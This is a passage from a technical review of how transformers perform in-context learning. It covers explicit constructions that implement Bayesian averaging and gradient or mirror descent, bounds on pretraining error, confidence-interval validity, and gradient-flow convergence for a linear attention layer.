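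The proof also needs a very large M. M grows as 1/b², where b is a level that the prompt's average likelihood under the prior almost always exceeds. This level shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. For 50 flips of a coin whose bias is uniform between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.01, the proof's formula gives about 4 × 10³⁸ candidates, though a few hundred evenly spaced biases would be enough. For a weight vector with 20 entries, however, even ten values per entry make 10²⁰ candidates.

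A transformer can be constructed to carry out the inference exactly when the candidates form a short, known list. *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (Pathak, Sen and colleagues, 2023) considers m known weight vectors in d dimensions, one of which generates the whole prompt. Each input and its output occupy separate positions in the prompt, so the network first copies every input into the position of its output. For each of the m vectors, it then computes the residuals, squares them, and sums the squares with the factor −1/(2σ²). A softmax over the m totals gives the weights that the network uses to average the m predictions for the query.

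This takes nine operations and a width of 2d + 4m + 2 numbers per position. According to the paper's proposition, each operation fits into one layer, but the proof builds the softmax from smaller operations, so the network may have more than nine layers. The weights work for only one prompt length, and the theorem does not bound their size. For 20 vectors in 20 dimensions, the width is 122, well below the width of 256 in the 12-layer networks that Pathak and colleagues trained.

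### Gradient descent in linear attention

When the hypotheses are too many to list, a network can fit one to the examples instead. For linear regression with weight matrix W, the squared-error loss on the n examples and the change from one step of gradient descent with learning rate η are

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|Wx_i-y_i\|^2,\qquad \Delta W=-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Wx_i-y_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

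Starting from W = 0, the first step gives ΔW = (η/n) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ. The prediction for the query input x is therefore

$$\Delta W\,x=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x\cdot x_i)\,\eta\,y_i$$

This is linear attention with x as the vector q, xᵢ as the keys and ηyᵢ as the values. One layer with one head performs one gradient step exactly, using d + 1 numbers per position when the output is a single number. The weights are small and explicit. The key and query matrices select the input, and the value matrix selects the output and multiplies it by η.

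*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* proves this for any starting matrix W₀, with the residuals W₀xᵢ − yᵢ in place of the outputs. The layer also replaces each example's output yⱼ with yⱼ − ΔWxⱼ, the part that the first step did not fit. A second layer of the same form therefore takes the second step of gradient descent, and L layers take L steps.

On the prompt from the table, with η = 0.2, the first layer gives a slope of 0.8, the second 1.2 and the third 1.4. Each layer halves the distance to the least-squares slope, 1.6. With η = 0.4, a single layer reaches 1.6 and predicts 4.8, but only because this learning rate suits the inputs. If every input and output doubled, the least-squares slope would still be 1.6, but the same layer would give a slope of 6.4. In several dimensions, one step can also be too large in one direction and too small in another.

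Least squares does not use the prior. If the slope has a standard normal prior, the Bayes predictor is ridge regression, which penalises large weights. In this example, ridge regression gives a slope of 8/6 = 1.33 and predicts 4.0, while least squares predicts 4.8. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) built a chain of ordinary transformer layers that takes one gradient step with weight decay. Weight decay acts as the ridge penalty because it shrinks the weights at every step. The single linear layer is much simpler than this chain, but it has no softmax.

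*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea from squared error to a broad class of smooth convex losses, including logistic regression. The construction's attention layers use max(0, score)/n instead of the softmax. A network with L + 1 layers approximates L gradient steps, with an error that grows only in proportion to L. On a smooth convex loss with a small enough learning rate, a gradient step never moves two points further apart, so the errors from each layer add up instead of compounding.

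Bai and colleagues describe their bounds on layers, heads and weight norms as mild. To measure a network's norm, they add up the sizes of the weight matrices in each layer and take the largest total. Their pretraining results depend on this norm only through its logarithm, so even large weights add little to the amount of pretraining data required.

### Choosing an algorithm from the prompt

The right ridge penalty depends on the noise level, which can differ between prompts, so Bai and colleagues construct a transformer that chooses a penalty for each prompt. It splits the examples into a training part and a validation part, fits ridge regression with several penalties to the training part, and uses the fit with the lowest error on the validation part. On the small prompt, training on (1, 1.2) gives a slope of 1.2 without a penalty and 0.6 with a penalty of 1. The squared errors on (2, 3.4)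 are 1.00 and 4.84, so the network would choose no penalty, although a single validation example gives a very noisy estimate of the error.

A second mechanism computes a summary statistic of the prompt before any fitting. For example, it can check whether every output is 0 or 1, then run logistic regression if so and linear regression if not. This check takes little computation when the data types are obviously different, but it doesn't help distinguish noise levels.

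Selecting one predictor by its validation error differs from Bayesian inference, which averages over the noise levels, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Bai and colleagues nevertheless prove that the validation method comes close to the Bayes predictor's error on linear models with mixed noise. In their experiment, a single transformer trained on noise levels 0.1 and 0.5 approached the best possible error on both after 20 examples. No ridge regression with a fixed penalty did as well on both, and transformers trained on one noise level did worse on the other. We cannot tell from these errors alone whether the trained network picks one penalty or averages over both.

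### Several hypotheses in one prompt

Pathak and colleagues' network stores the candidates in its weights. Jin, Balasubramanian and Lai (2024), in *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions*, point out that the candidates are unknown in practice. They consider K unknown regression weight vectors, with one drawn separately for each example, so a single prompt mixes several hypotheses.

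Their network runs expectation–maximisation, the classical method for such data. The method alternates between estimating how likely each vector is to have produced each example and refitting the vectors with the examples weighted by those estimates. The network refits by T steps of gradient descent. It needs at most four heads per layer and on the order of T ln(n/d) layers, and it uses the same kind of attention as Bai and colleagues' network. The theorem does not give the width or the weight norms.

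The guarantee requires well-separated vectors. The signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the smallest distance between two of the vectors divided by the standard deviation of the noise, must be at least

$$C\,K\rho\,\ln(K\rho)$$

where ρ is the ratio of the most common vector's probability to the rarest one's, and C is an unspecified constant. With equally common vectors, the threshold is 1.4C for two of them and 23C for ten. If the prompt is also long enough, the network's prediction comes within about √(d/n) of its target with high probability, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on K and ρ.

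The query's vector is drawn separately, so the examples carry no information about which one it is, and the best prediction uses the average of the K vectors weighted by their probabilities. Ordinary least squares on the prompt estimates this average, also with an error of order √(d/n), without requiring the vectors to be separated. Expectation–maximisation is therefore unnecessary if prediction is the only goal, and the separation matters only for recovering the individual vectors.

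A second theorem covers that task for two equally likely vectors, β and −β, whose average is zero. Up to logarithmic factors, the error in estimating β is of order √(d/n) when the signal-to-noise ratio is above roughly (d/n)^(1/4), and of order (d/n)^(1/4) when the ratio is below that threshold. With 10,000 examples per dimension, these errors are about 0.01 and 0.1. Low signal also requires a much deeper network, with about √(n/d) layers instead of ln(n/d). Jin and colleagues attribute the stricter condition for general K to their proof technique. In their simulations, trained transformers still did well with low signal and three or more vectors.

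### Mirror descent on mixture weights

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies sequences in which each new token depends on just one of the previous m tokens. The token g places back is chosen with probability λ_g, and this choice is hidden. A table π then gives the new token's probabilities based on the chosen token. The table is the same for all sequences, so the network can store it in its parameters. The mixture weights λ change with every sequence, so the network has to infer them from the prompt.

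The Bayes predictor uses the posterior mean of λ, which has no closed formula. D'Angelo and Flammarion replace it with one step of mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent for quantities that must be positive and sum to one. It multiplies each weight by an exponential and rescales the results. Starting from equal weights, one step gives

$$\hat\lambda_g\propto\exp\Big(\eta\,m\sum_k\gamma_k(g)\Big),\qquad \gamma_k(g)=\frac{p_k(g)}{p_k(1)+\dots+p_k(m)}$$

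Here p_k(g) is the probability that the table π assigns to token k given the token g places before it. Dividing p_k(g) by its sum over all m places gives γ_k(g), the probability that the token g places back produced token k, if all m places were equally likely beforehand. Three softmax attention layers with one head each, and no feed-forward layers, can compute the estimate of λ. The first layer uses ln π as its attention score, so its attention weights are exactly the γ_k(g). The second layer averages these weights over the sequence. The third uses the averages times a learned constant as its attention scores, so its attention weights equal the estimated λ. The output matrix then applies the table π.

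Large biases keep attention away from irrelevant positions. The result is exact only as these biases go to infinity, so it has no finite norm bound. Each layer appends its output to its input instead of adding the two, so with s possible tokens the vectors grow to 8s + 7m numbers.

One step of mirror descent is close to Bayesian inference when there is little evidence. D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that its estimate agrees with the posterior mean to first order if η = 1/(m + 1). For m = 2 and a single informative token, with γ equal to 0.8 for the nearer predecessor and 0.2 for the other, the posterior mean of the nearer one's weight is 0.600 and one step gives 0.599. With 100 tokens, of which 60 favor the nearer predecessor this strongly and 40 favor the other, the posterior mean is 0.66, but one step with the same η gives 0.9997.

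The average in the second layer prevents this runaway confidence because it amounts to a learning rate that shrinks with the sequence length. However, it also discards the amount of evidence. With a constant of 5.7 in the third layer, the estimate is the correct 0.66 after the 100 tokens, but 0.97 instead of 0.60 after a single token. A few more steps of mirror descent bring the estimate much closer to the posterior mean on long sequences. But running mirror descent to convergence yields the maximum-likelihood estimate, which would put all the weight on the nearer predecessor after a single token.

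### Broad classes of functions

Gradient descent has general guarantees mainly for convex problems, and methods that rely on it share this limit. In *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) avoid the limit by first making a non-linear problem linear. They prove that a fixed set of m features, each a ramp-shaped function of the input along one direction, can approximate every function in a broad class by a weighted sum in which the absolute values of the weights have a small total. The network computes the features and then finds the weights from the prompt with the Lasso, a form of least squares that penalises this total. Successive layers carry out the steps of a standard Lasso algorithm.

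The network has L layers, a constant number of heads and d + 2m + 7 numbers per position. Its attention uses a logistic function of each score instead of the softmax. With high probability over the n examples, and apart from a constant factor, its expected squared error is at most

$$\Big(\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n}}+\frac{m}{L}\Big)\,C(C+\sigma)+\frac{C^2\ln\mathcal N}{m}$$

C measures how quickly the functions in the class can vary, σ is the noise level, and 𝒩 is the number of function–input pairs needed to approximate the whole class. The theorem has no norm bound. It holds for every function in the class, not just on average over a prior, so it doesn't establish how close the prediction is to the Bayes predictor.

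More features reduce the last term but require more layers. With C = 1, little noise, ln 𝒩 = 100 and a target error of 0.01, the formula gives about 10,000 examples, 10,000 features and a million layers, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound also falls only as 1/√n, whereas least squares has an error proportional to d/n when the true function is linear. The table compares the sizes of the constructions.

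| Construction | Layers | Numbers per position | Weight norms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 3 | 4M + 1 | No bound | Bayes gap at most ε |
| Pathak and colleagues | 9 operations | 2d + 4m + 2 | No bound | Exact Bayes predictor |
| One linear attention layer | 1 per step | d + 1 | Explicit and small | Exact gradient step |
| Bai and colleagues | L + 1 for L steps | Not fixed in advance | Mild bounds | Error proportional to L |
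| Jin and colleagues | Order T ln(n/d) | Not stated | Not stated | Error of order √(d/n) |
| D'Angelo and Flammarion | 3 | Up to 8s + 7m | Infinite in the limit | Exact mirror-descent step |
| Li and colleagues | L | d + 2m + 7 | Not stated | Bound above |

### From written weights to trained weights

Training is not guaranteed to find weights like these. The mirror-descent construction needs infinite biases, and Ma and colleagues' network needs feed-forward layers of unknown width and two attention layers that do nothing. The training loss also depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't distinguish the constructed weights from others that predict equally well. Even in the single linear layer, doubling the values and halving the keys leaves every output unchanged. Jin and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges for a single linear attention layer, but not for the deep network that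 runs expectation–maximisation.

In very small networks, researchers can compare trained weights directly with those of a construction. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* does this for noise-free regression with 10 inputs and 10 examples. After correction for rescaling, the weights of a trained linear attention layer matched the constructed weights. Weights halfway between the two gave the same loss, and the trained and constructed layers also had matching losses on test inputs of a different scale. This is strong evidence that the trained layer implements gradient descent, although a single linear layer could implement few other algorithms. D'Angelo and Flammarion also found that trained networks had attention patterns and a transition table close to those of their construction.

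For larger networks, the evidence is usually that their predictions match those of a known method. Pathak and colleagues compared their trained transformers with six methods, which either averaged over the weight vectors or picked the best-fitting one, and used either the true vectors or estimates of them. The posterior mean, computed with the true vectors, was the closest match in every setting. This is evidence against the networks picking one vector, because picking and averaging give different predictions when the prompt leaves the vector in doubt. It does not establish that the networks run the nine operations. When they rescaled the inputs, the transformers' errors grew more than those of the posterior mean, so the networks had not learned a formula that works on all inputs.

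### A known target: the likelihood-ratio test

Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained transformers on a problem with a known best rule and examined their internals. Each prompt held 32 points in 16 dimensions, each labelled with one of two classes, and the network had to classify a further point x. When the distributions of the two classes are known, no rule beats the likelihood-ratio test, which compares the probability of x under each. The networks had two layers, four heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers.

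In the first task, the classes had unit variance and means k + μ and k − μ, where μ had length 1 and the shift k changed with every prompt. The log-likelihood ratio is then 2μ·(x − k), a linear function of x. In the second task, both classes had mean zero but different variances, so the ratio depends only on the squared length of x.

| | Shifted means | Different variances |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 78.3% | 83.0% |
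| Accuracy of the test with the true parameters | 84.6% | 84.0% |
| Linear correlation with the true log ratio | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The low correlation on the variance task is harmless. The network's scores follow a curved scale, but they rank the points almost exactly as the true ratio does, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Most of the gap of about six points on the first task arises because the test uses the true μ and k, while the network must estimate them from 32 points. Chaudhry and Gadkari instead interpret the gap as a sign that the network only approximates the optimal rule.

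Comparing x with the average of each class is about the best any method can do. With 16 points per class, the noise in the estimate of μ has a total variance of about 0.5, while μ itself has a squared length of 1. This noise reduces the expected accuracy from 84% to about 79%, less than one percentage point above the network's. On the variance task, each class provides about 256 squared coordinates, so the estimates are precise and accuracy falls only slightly.

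Larger shifts gave clearer evidence that the network was approximating. When Chaudhry and Gadkari tripled the typical size of k at test time, accuracy fell to 64.7% and the correlation with the true ratio fell to 0.57. Comparing x with the class averages works equally well for any shift, so the network had matched that rule's accuracy on familiar prompts without computing the same thing in general.

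Chaudhry and Gadkari also ruled out a simple mechanism that averages the examples' labels, weighted by each example's similarity to x. Its output correlated with the network's at only about 0.33 on the first task. They then decoded the network's intermediate states as if they were final outputs. On the shifted means, these states already correlated with the true ratio, and several first-layer heads contributed directly to the decision. On the variances, the correlation stayed near zero until the final output. They suggest that the heads' outputs combine like votes on the linear task, while on the other task the first layer prepares quantities such as squared lengths. But a linear readout would miss a squared length stored non-linearly, and these correlations cannot establish the mechanism without experiments that alter the internal states.

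In one variant they trained, each input and its label occupied separate positions, and accuracy on the first task fell to chance. Pathak and colleagues' network needs extra operations to bring such pairs together. Two layers may be too few for those operations, or training may not have found them. Accuracy also fell to chance in a second variant, where the key and query matrices stayed at their random starting values. Chaudhry and Gadkari conclude that the network must learn a measure of similarity. However, Ma and colleagues' construction needs only uniform attention and very wide feed-forward layers, so the failure of this small network with random attention doesn't show that the inference itself requires such a measure.

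## How close finite pretraining comes to the Bayes predictor

Even if an optimiser finds the network with the lowest squared error on N pretraining prompts of p examples each, that network can differ from the Bayes predictor for two reasons. The network class may not contain an exact match for the Bayes predictor, which causes approximation error. The network can also fit chance patterns in the random sample of N prompts, which causes generalisation error. A larger network lowers the approximation error but usually needs more prompts to keep the generalisation error low.

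### The bound for uniform attention

Wakayama and Suzuki bound both errors for a network with one uniform-attention layer. An encoder turns each example into m positive features that sum to one, and a decoder predicts the output from their average and the query. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the expected Bayes gap of the best fit is at most

$$m^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac{m}{pN}+\frac{1}{N}$$

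The first term is the approximation error and the other two are the generalisation error. Here d is the number of inputs plus one, because each example also has an output. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, describes how smooth the Bayes predictor is. Moving every example in the prompt by a distance r changes the prediction by at most L·r^α, where L is a constant.

The first term comes from approximating the prompt with a histogram. The proof divides the space of possible examples into m equal cells, and the encoder records which cell each example falls in, with slightly blurred borders between cells. Averaging these records gives the share of examples in each cell, and the decoder predicts as if every example lay at a fixed point in its cell. The cells have sides of length about m^(−1/d), so this rounding shifts the prediction by about m^(−α/d), and squaring the shift gives the first term.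 The histogram has m entries regardless of prompt length, so the number of features does not have to grow with the prompt.

The second term falls as pN grows because the network predicts the next output after every example, so each prompt supplies p prediction errors to learn from. But all the errors in one prompt share a hypothesis, so the pretraining data contain only N draws from the prior, and the 1/N term remains however long the prompts are.

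Making the first two terms equal gives m = (pN)^(d/(d+2α)), and the bound becomes

$$(pN)^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}+\frac{1}{N}$$

The table shows what this means for α = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Inputs | d | Features m at pN = 1 million | First part of the bound at pN = 1 million | pN needed for 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 6 | 32,000 | 0.03 | 10¹² |
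| 10 | 11 | 120,000 | 0.12 | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 20 | 21 | 300,000 | 0.30 | 3 × 10³⁴ |

With ten inputs, 120,000 cells amount to only about three along each axis. Halving the first part takes 4 times as much data with one input and about 90 times as much with ten. The second part matters when there are few prompts. If the million predictions come from 100 prompts of 10,000 examples, 1/N is 0.01, ten times the first part for a single input.

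These figures are probably far too pessimistic for simple task families. Garg and colleagues' transformers came very close to least squares with 20 inputs, although the table implies that this would take an impossible amount of data. The bound assumes only that the Bayes predictor is smooth, so it doesn't improve when the tasks are linear. Wakayama and Suzuki note that the first part of the bound matches the best possible rate for estimating a smooth probability density, but that is a different problem, so the match doesn't show that the bound is tight for the Bayes gap.

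### Smoothness and prompt length

The smoothness condition also requires that changing one of k examples move the prediction by at most about L/k. This can fail when there are two separate hypotheses, such as coins A and B. Turning one head into a tail divides the odds for coin A by 4, however many flips there are. If the odds were 2 to 1 for coin A, they become 2 to 1 for coin B, and the forecast drops from 0.7 to 0.6. To allow that drop with 100 flips, L would have to be at least 10, and it would have to keep growing with the length of the prompt.

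Wakayama and Suzuki answer that the condition only has to hold on most prompts. When the task families are well separated, prompts that leave the odds between them nearly even become exponentially rare. Separation therefore also helps keep the Bayes predictor smooth enough for a network to approximate.

A more serious problem, as with the coin flips, is that averaging discards the number of examples, and this decoder has no other way to get it. Suppose f is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the noise is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The Bayes prediction is 0.33 after one output of 0 and 0.20 after two outputs of 0, but the network must give both prompts the same answer, so its Bayes gap cannot shrink to zero whatever m and N are. The proof constructs a decoder for one prompt length at a time, but the theorem averages the error of a single network over all lengths up to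 p. The argument for the first term is sound when all prompts have the same length, but for mixed lengths the decoder would need the number of examples as an extra input.

### The measured gap

Wakayama and Suzuki tested how p and N affect the Bayes gap, using a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer. Each example had five normally distributed inputs, and each prompt came from one of two families of functions, either linear in the inputs or linear in their hyperbolic tangents. The Bayes predictor has a closed form in this case. They trained models with N between 128 and 8,192 and p between 1 and 15, and measured each model's gap on 1,000 new prompts. The gap generally fell as p or N rose.

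They then fitted three formulas to all the measured gaps together. R² is the share of the variation in the gaps that a formula accounts for.

| Formula | R² |
|---|---|
| a + b(pN)^(−β) + c/N | 0.912 |
| a + bN^(−β) | 0.030 |
| a + cp^(−γ) | 0.016 |

The fit is good evidence that both p and N matter, but weaker evidence for the product pN, because the comparison doesn't include a formula in which they contribute separately. The joint formula also has four adjustable numbers, while the others have three. The team tested each model on prompts of the length used in its training, so a larger p changed the test as well as the amount of training data. Wakayama and Suzuki claim support only for the general form of the bound, not for its exponents or constants.

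The theorem also doesn't cover the experiment, because GPT-2 uses softmax attention, the inputs and functions are unbounded, and 10,000 training steps are not guaranteed to reach the best fit.

With far more data (12.8 million prompts of 15 examples), the gap fell below 0.01. For comparison, the noise-free outputs in the linear family have a variance of 50. In a harder test with three families, at the lowest noise level, the transformer's squared error after one example was 19.15, and the Bayes predictor's, which is the unavoidable error, was 18.03. After five examples, the errors were 0.156 and 0.109. The gap shrank from about 1.1 to 0.05, but it grew from 6% of the unavoidable error to 43%.

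### Predicting probabilities instead of numbers

Language models output token probabilities, and squared error is not the natural measure for these. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, a different team from Zhang, Frei and Bartlett) analyses this case. It first shows that a perfectly pretrained model does Bayesian model averaging, which is another name for what the Bayes predictor does. This result follows from the rules of probability alone, so it holds for any architecture. The paper offers this as a partial explanation of why Xie and colleagues' LSTMs also learned in context.

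The classical bound on total log loss then applies to the model. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the model's average log loss over t examples exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most ln(1,000)/t, or 0.069 nats after 100 examples. Zhang and colleagues prove that the bound also holds relative to the hypothesis that best fits the prompt, which is a slightly stricter standard.

Real pretraining adds an error that does not shrink with t. Zhang and colleagues measure it in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Their bound again has an approximation part, which falls exponentially with the transformer's depth, and a generalisation part, which falls more slowly than 1/N, where N is the number of pretraining tokens. If the pretraining error contributed 0.05 nats per example, the excess loss with 1,000 hypotheses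 would be mostly pretraining error after about 140 examples, and longer prompts would help little.

Zhang and colleagues derive the model's error from the pretraining data, whereas Xie and colleagues and Wies and colleagues assume that it is zero or small. A small error in total variation can still include serious mistakes. If a model gives a rare token zero probability, it is close to the truth in total variation, but its log loss is infinite when the token appears.

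### What the bounded quantities are for

Wakayama and Suzuki restrict the inputs, the functions, and the network's outputs and weights. Each restriction supports a different step of the proof.

A histogram with finitely many cells can cover only a bounded region. The noise is unbounded, but its tails are as thin as a normal distribution's, so the proof ignores values so large that they almost never occur. With p = 10 and pN = 1 million, the cutoff is about 8 times the noise scale, and it grows so slowly with more data that it adds only logarithmic factors. The theorem excludes normally distributed inputs, but the same approach should work for them. Heavy-tailed inputs would weaken the bound more. If the largest of pN inputs grows as (pN)^(1/4), the cells must be larger to cover the inputs, and for d = 2 and α = 1 the first part of the bound shrinks as (pN)^(−1/4) instead of (pN)^(−1/2). At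 a million predictions, that is 0.03 instead of 0.001.

**Functions.** The bound B on |f| keeps the outputs within the region the histogram covers and limits the loss on the rare prompts the proof ignores. A linear function with normally distributed weights has no such bound, so Wakayama and Suzuki cut off the tails of the prior in their worked example.

The same limit appears in their theorem on the posterior variance. For T task families, of which the true one has prior probability π, the posterior variance after k examples is at most the worst-case error of the best method for the true family, plus

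$$5B^2\Big(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}e^{-Dk/2}+(T-1)e^{-Ck}\Big)$$

D is the smallest average evidence per example against a wrong family, and C also depends on how much that evidence fluctuates. Confusion between families can add at most 5B² to the variance per unit of posterior weight. Up to B² comes from the different variances within the families and up to 4B² from their different predictions. Without a bound on f, a family with a posterior weight of one in a million could dominate the variance if its predictions were large enough.

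The network clips its predictions to a fixed range. Without clipping, a network could fit all the pretraining prompts and still output 1,000,000 on a type of prompt that occurs once in a million. A sample of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly include none of that type, but that output would add about a million to the expected squared error. If the functions and the clipped outputs both lie between −1 and 1, errors on those prompts add at most 0.000004. Clipping never moves a prediction further from the Bayes predictor's value, as long as the range contains that value.

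The proof needs bounded weights to control generalisation error. It replaces infinitely many networks with a finite list of representatives by comparing encoders on a fine grid of examples. Two encoders that agree on the grid nearly agree everywhere, but only if their outputs cannot change much between neighbouring grid points. Bounded weights limit how much each layer can stretch a vector, and the product of these limits over the layers bounds how fast the output can change.

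The limits on the weights cannot be too tight, however, because an encoder needs steep slopes to separate small cells. Wakayama and Suzuki let the product of the stretching factors grow as m^(1/d) for the encoder and √m for the decoder. With m = 1,000 features and d = 2, both are about 32, apart from constants. The generalisation error depends on these limits only through their logarithms, so allowing fairly large weights adds little to the error.

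### Learnability without a bound on the weights

Ma and colleagues remove the limits on the inputs and the weights by measuring the complexity of a network class by its pseudo-dimension. This is the largest number of prompts for which, with a suitable threshold for each prompt, the networks can produce every pattern of outputs above and below the thresholds. For example, straight lines y = ax + b have a pseudo-dimension of 2. A class with few parameters can still have a large pseudo-dimension. The waves sin(ωx) have one parameter, but their pseudo-dimension is infinite because they can oscillate fast enough to produce any pattern on arbitrarily many points.

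Ma and colleagues therefore have to rule out such oscillation in transformers with arbitrarily large weights. They use model theory, a branch of logic that studies which sets formulas can define. A transformer with softmax attention and common activation functions can be written as a formula using addition, multiplication, division, the exponential function and the normal distribution function. Every set of real numbers that such formulas define consists of finitely many points and intervals. A sine wave has infinitely many isolated zeros, so these formulas cannot define its set of zeros. A known theorem then implies that the pseudo-dimension is finite for any fixed architecture.

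For T pretraining prompts, the expected Bayes gap of the clipped best fit is at most twice the smallest gap that any network in the class achieves, plus

$$\frac{C\,(\ln T)^3\times\text{pseudo-dimension}}{T}$$

The universal approximation construction makes the first part as small as desired in a wide enough network. The second part then vanishes as T grows. The best fit thus comes arbitrarily close to the Bayes predictor, which Ma and colleagues call learnability.

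The construction gives no explicit width for the network, and the logical argument proves that the pseudo-dimension is finite but does not give its value. If C were 1 and the pseudo-dimension a million, the second part would exceed 1 at ten billion prompts and be about 0.02 at a trillion. Ma and colleagues also count only one prediction per prompt, so longer prompts do not reduce this error, although they do in Wakayama and Suzuki's bound.

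The functions and the noise density must still be bounded, because the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires bounded terms, to show that the construction's average over random candidates is accurate. The generalisation step still requires clipping and thin-tailed noise.

Even without explicit sizes, Ma and colleagues can use learnability to study the Bayes predictor in place of the trained network. They consider a prior that mixes functions of several degrees of smoothness. For functions of smoothness s with q inputs, the squared error after n examples falls as n^(−2s/(2s+q)). No method can achieve a faster rate, even if it knows s in advance. With one input, 100 times as many examples reduce the error by a factor of about 40 for s = 2 and 60 for s = 4. The network width and number of pretraining prompts needed to reach this rate may depend on n in an unknown way.

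### From accurate predictions to valid confidence intervals

A small Bayes gap does not guarantee valid statistical inference. Suppose a model estimates an average from 10,000 observations with a standard error of 0.01 and a constant bias of 0.01. The Bayes gap is only 0.0001, but a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true value 83% of the time. With a million observations, the standard error falls to 0.001 while the bias stays the same, and the interval almost never contains the true value. For valid intervals, the gap must be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of observations.

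The Bayes predictor itself can also be unsuitable, because the prior pulls its estimates away from the truth. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines both problems. Semiparametric inference estimates one or a few numbers, such as the average effect of a treatment, when the rest of the data's distribution is unknown and possibly complicated. Classical methods correct for the unknown part with an influence function, which describes how much each observation should shift the estimate. Statisticians must derive this function separately for each quantity.

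Yan and colleagues instead pretrain a transformer on simulated datasets. For each one they draw a population, a quantity of interest and a sample size n, and compute the quantity's true value β₀. The transformer receives the dataset and the name of the quantity, and outputs an estimate β and a variance V. For a single number, the loss is

$$\frac12\ln V+\frac{n(\beta_0-\beta)^2}{2V}$$

This loss, averaged over the posterior, is lowest when β is the posterior mean and V is n times the posterior variance. On new data, the 95% confidence interval is β ± 1.96√(V/n).

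The main theorem gives conditions under which the posterior mean is efficient, meaning that no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. Under the prior, a population's log density is a sum of K basis functions with random coefficients, and the k-th coefficient has a standard deviation proportional to k^(−a), with a above 1. K must grow with the sample size n so that the sum can represent every influence function. But K³ and K^(2a) must both stay much smaller than n, which keeps the prior nearly flat over distances of 1/√n. For a = 1.5 and 10,000 observations, K must be well below 22. Under these conditions, the posterior mean makes the same correction as the classical methods without anyone deriving an influence function.

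For the transformer to inherit this property, Yan and colleagues require its parameter count to grow as K² and the number of simulated datasets to be at least on the order of K². Both figures omit logarithmic factors whose powers increase with the dimension of the data. In experiments on treatment effects, partially linear regression and survival times, the transformer generally had the lowest estimation error of the methods compared. Its confidence intervals had close to the intended coverage, and it took about 0.02 seconds per dataset.

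The guarantee holds for all but a vanishing share of populations, whereas classical inference requires validity in one fixed population. In K dimensions, the region around a single population can have a prior probability that shrinks exponentially with K, so a model can be badly wrong there with almost no effect on its average loss. Yan and colleagues find that the number of simulated datasets must grow exponentially with K to guarantee validity in a fixed population for every near-best fit. Intervals that contain the truth 95% of the time across simulated populations may therefore contain it much less often in the population a researcher is studying.

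## What gradient training is proved to find

The claim about training is the hardest of the four to prove, because a proof has to follow the weights from their starting values and rule out every point where gradient descent could stall. Such points can exist because attention multiplies its weights together, which makes the loss non-convex.

Two weights are enough to show the problem. Suppose each hypothesis is a slope w, the slopes and the inputs are standard normal, and the outputs have no noise. A linear attention layer with key–query weight u and value weight v predicts v·u·x times the average of the products yᵢxᵢ. With 40 examples, its expected squared error is

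$$1.05\,(vu)^2-2\,vu+1$$

The error reaches its minimum of 0.048 at v = u = 0.976 and at v = u = −0.976. Halfway between these points, both weights are zero and the error is 1, so the loss is not convex. The gradient is also zero there, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. Training that starts there stays there, and gradient flow from v = 0.5 and u = −0.5 also converges to zero.

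### Convergence for one linear layer

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that gradient flow avoids this trap if it starts in the right place. Each hypothesis is a weight vector w with d independent standard normal entries. The inputs are normal with a fixed covariance matrix Λ, and the outputs have no noise. They merge the key and query matrices into one matrix and the value and output matrices into another, and train on the expected loss, which is equivalent to training on infinitely many prompts of N examples each.

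At the start of training, every entry is zero except one number v in the value matrix and a d × d block U in the key–query matrix. The number v is set to a scale σ, and U is σ times the normalised product of a random matrix and its own transpose. Such a product has no negative eigenvalues, so U cannot start with the opposite sign to v. The entries that start at zero stay at zero because the hypotheses average to zero, so the analysis only has to track v and U.

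The proof uses a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, in which the squared length of the gradient is at least μ times the excess loss (the loss minus its minimum). Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, so the excess loss shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt). The flow therefore converges to a global minimum even though the loss is not convex.

In the two-weight example, with half the squared error as the loss, the inequality holds at each point with μ = 2.1(u² + v²), which is zero only when both weights are zero. The proof must therefore show that the weights stay away from that point. Zhang and colleagues choose σ small enough that the loss starts below the value it has whenever v = 0. Gradient flow never raises the loss, so v never reaches zero. For standard normal inputs with d = 10 and N = 40, any σ below 0.70 is small enough. A very small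 σ also works, but training is slow because the guaranteed μ shrinks in proportion to σ².

### What the trained layer computes

At the end of training, the layer's prediction for a query x after M test examples is

$$\hat y=x^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_i x_i\Big),\qquad \Gamma=\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Lambda}{N}\,I$$

Here tr Λ is the sum of the input variances and I is the identity matrix. In a long prompt, the average of yᵢxᵢ approaches Λw, so the layer has to multiply it by Λ⁻¹ to recover w. The matrix it uses is learned in pretraining and then fixed, so the layer fails when the test inputs have a different covariance. Γ is larger than Λ because the average over N examples is noisy, and shrinking a noisy estimate lowers its expected error.

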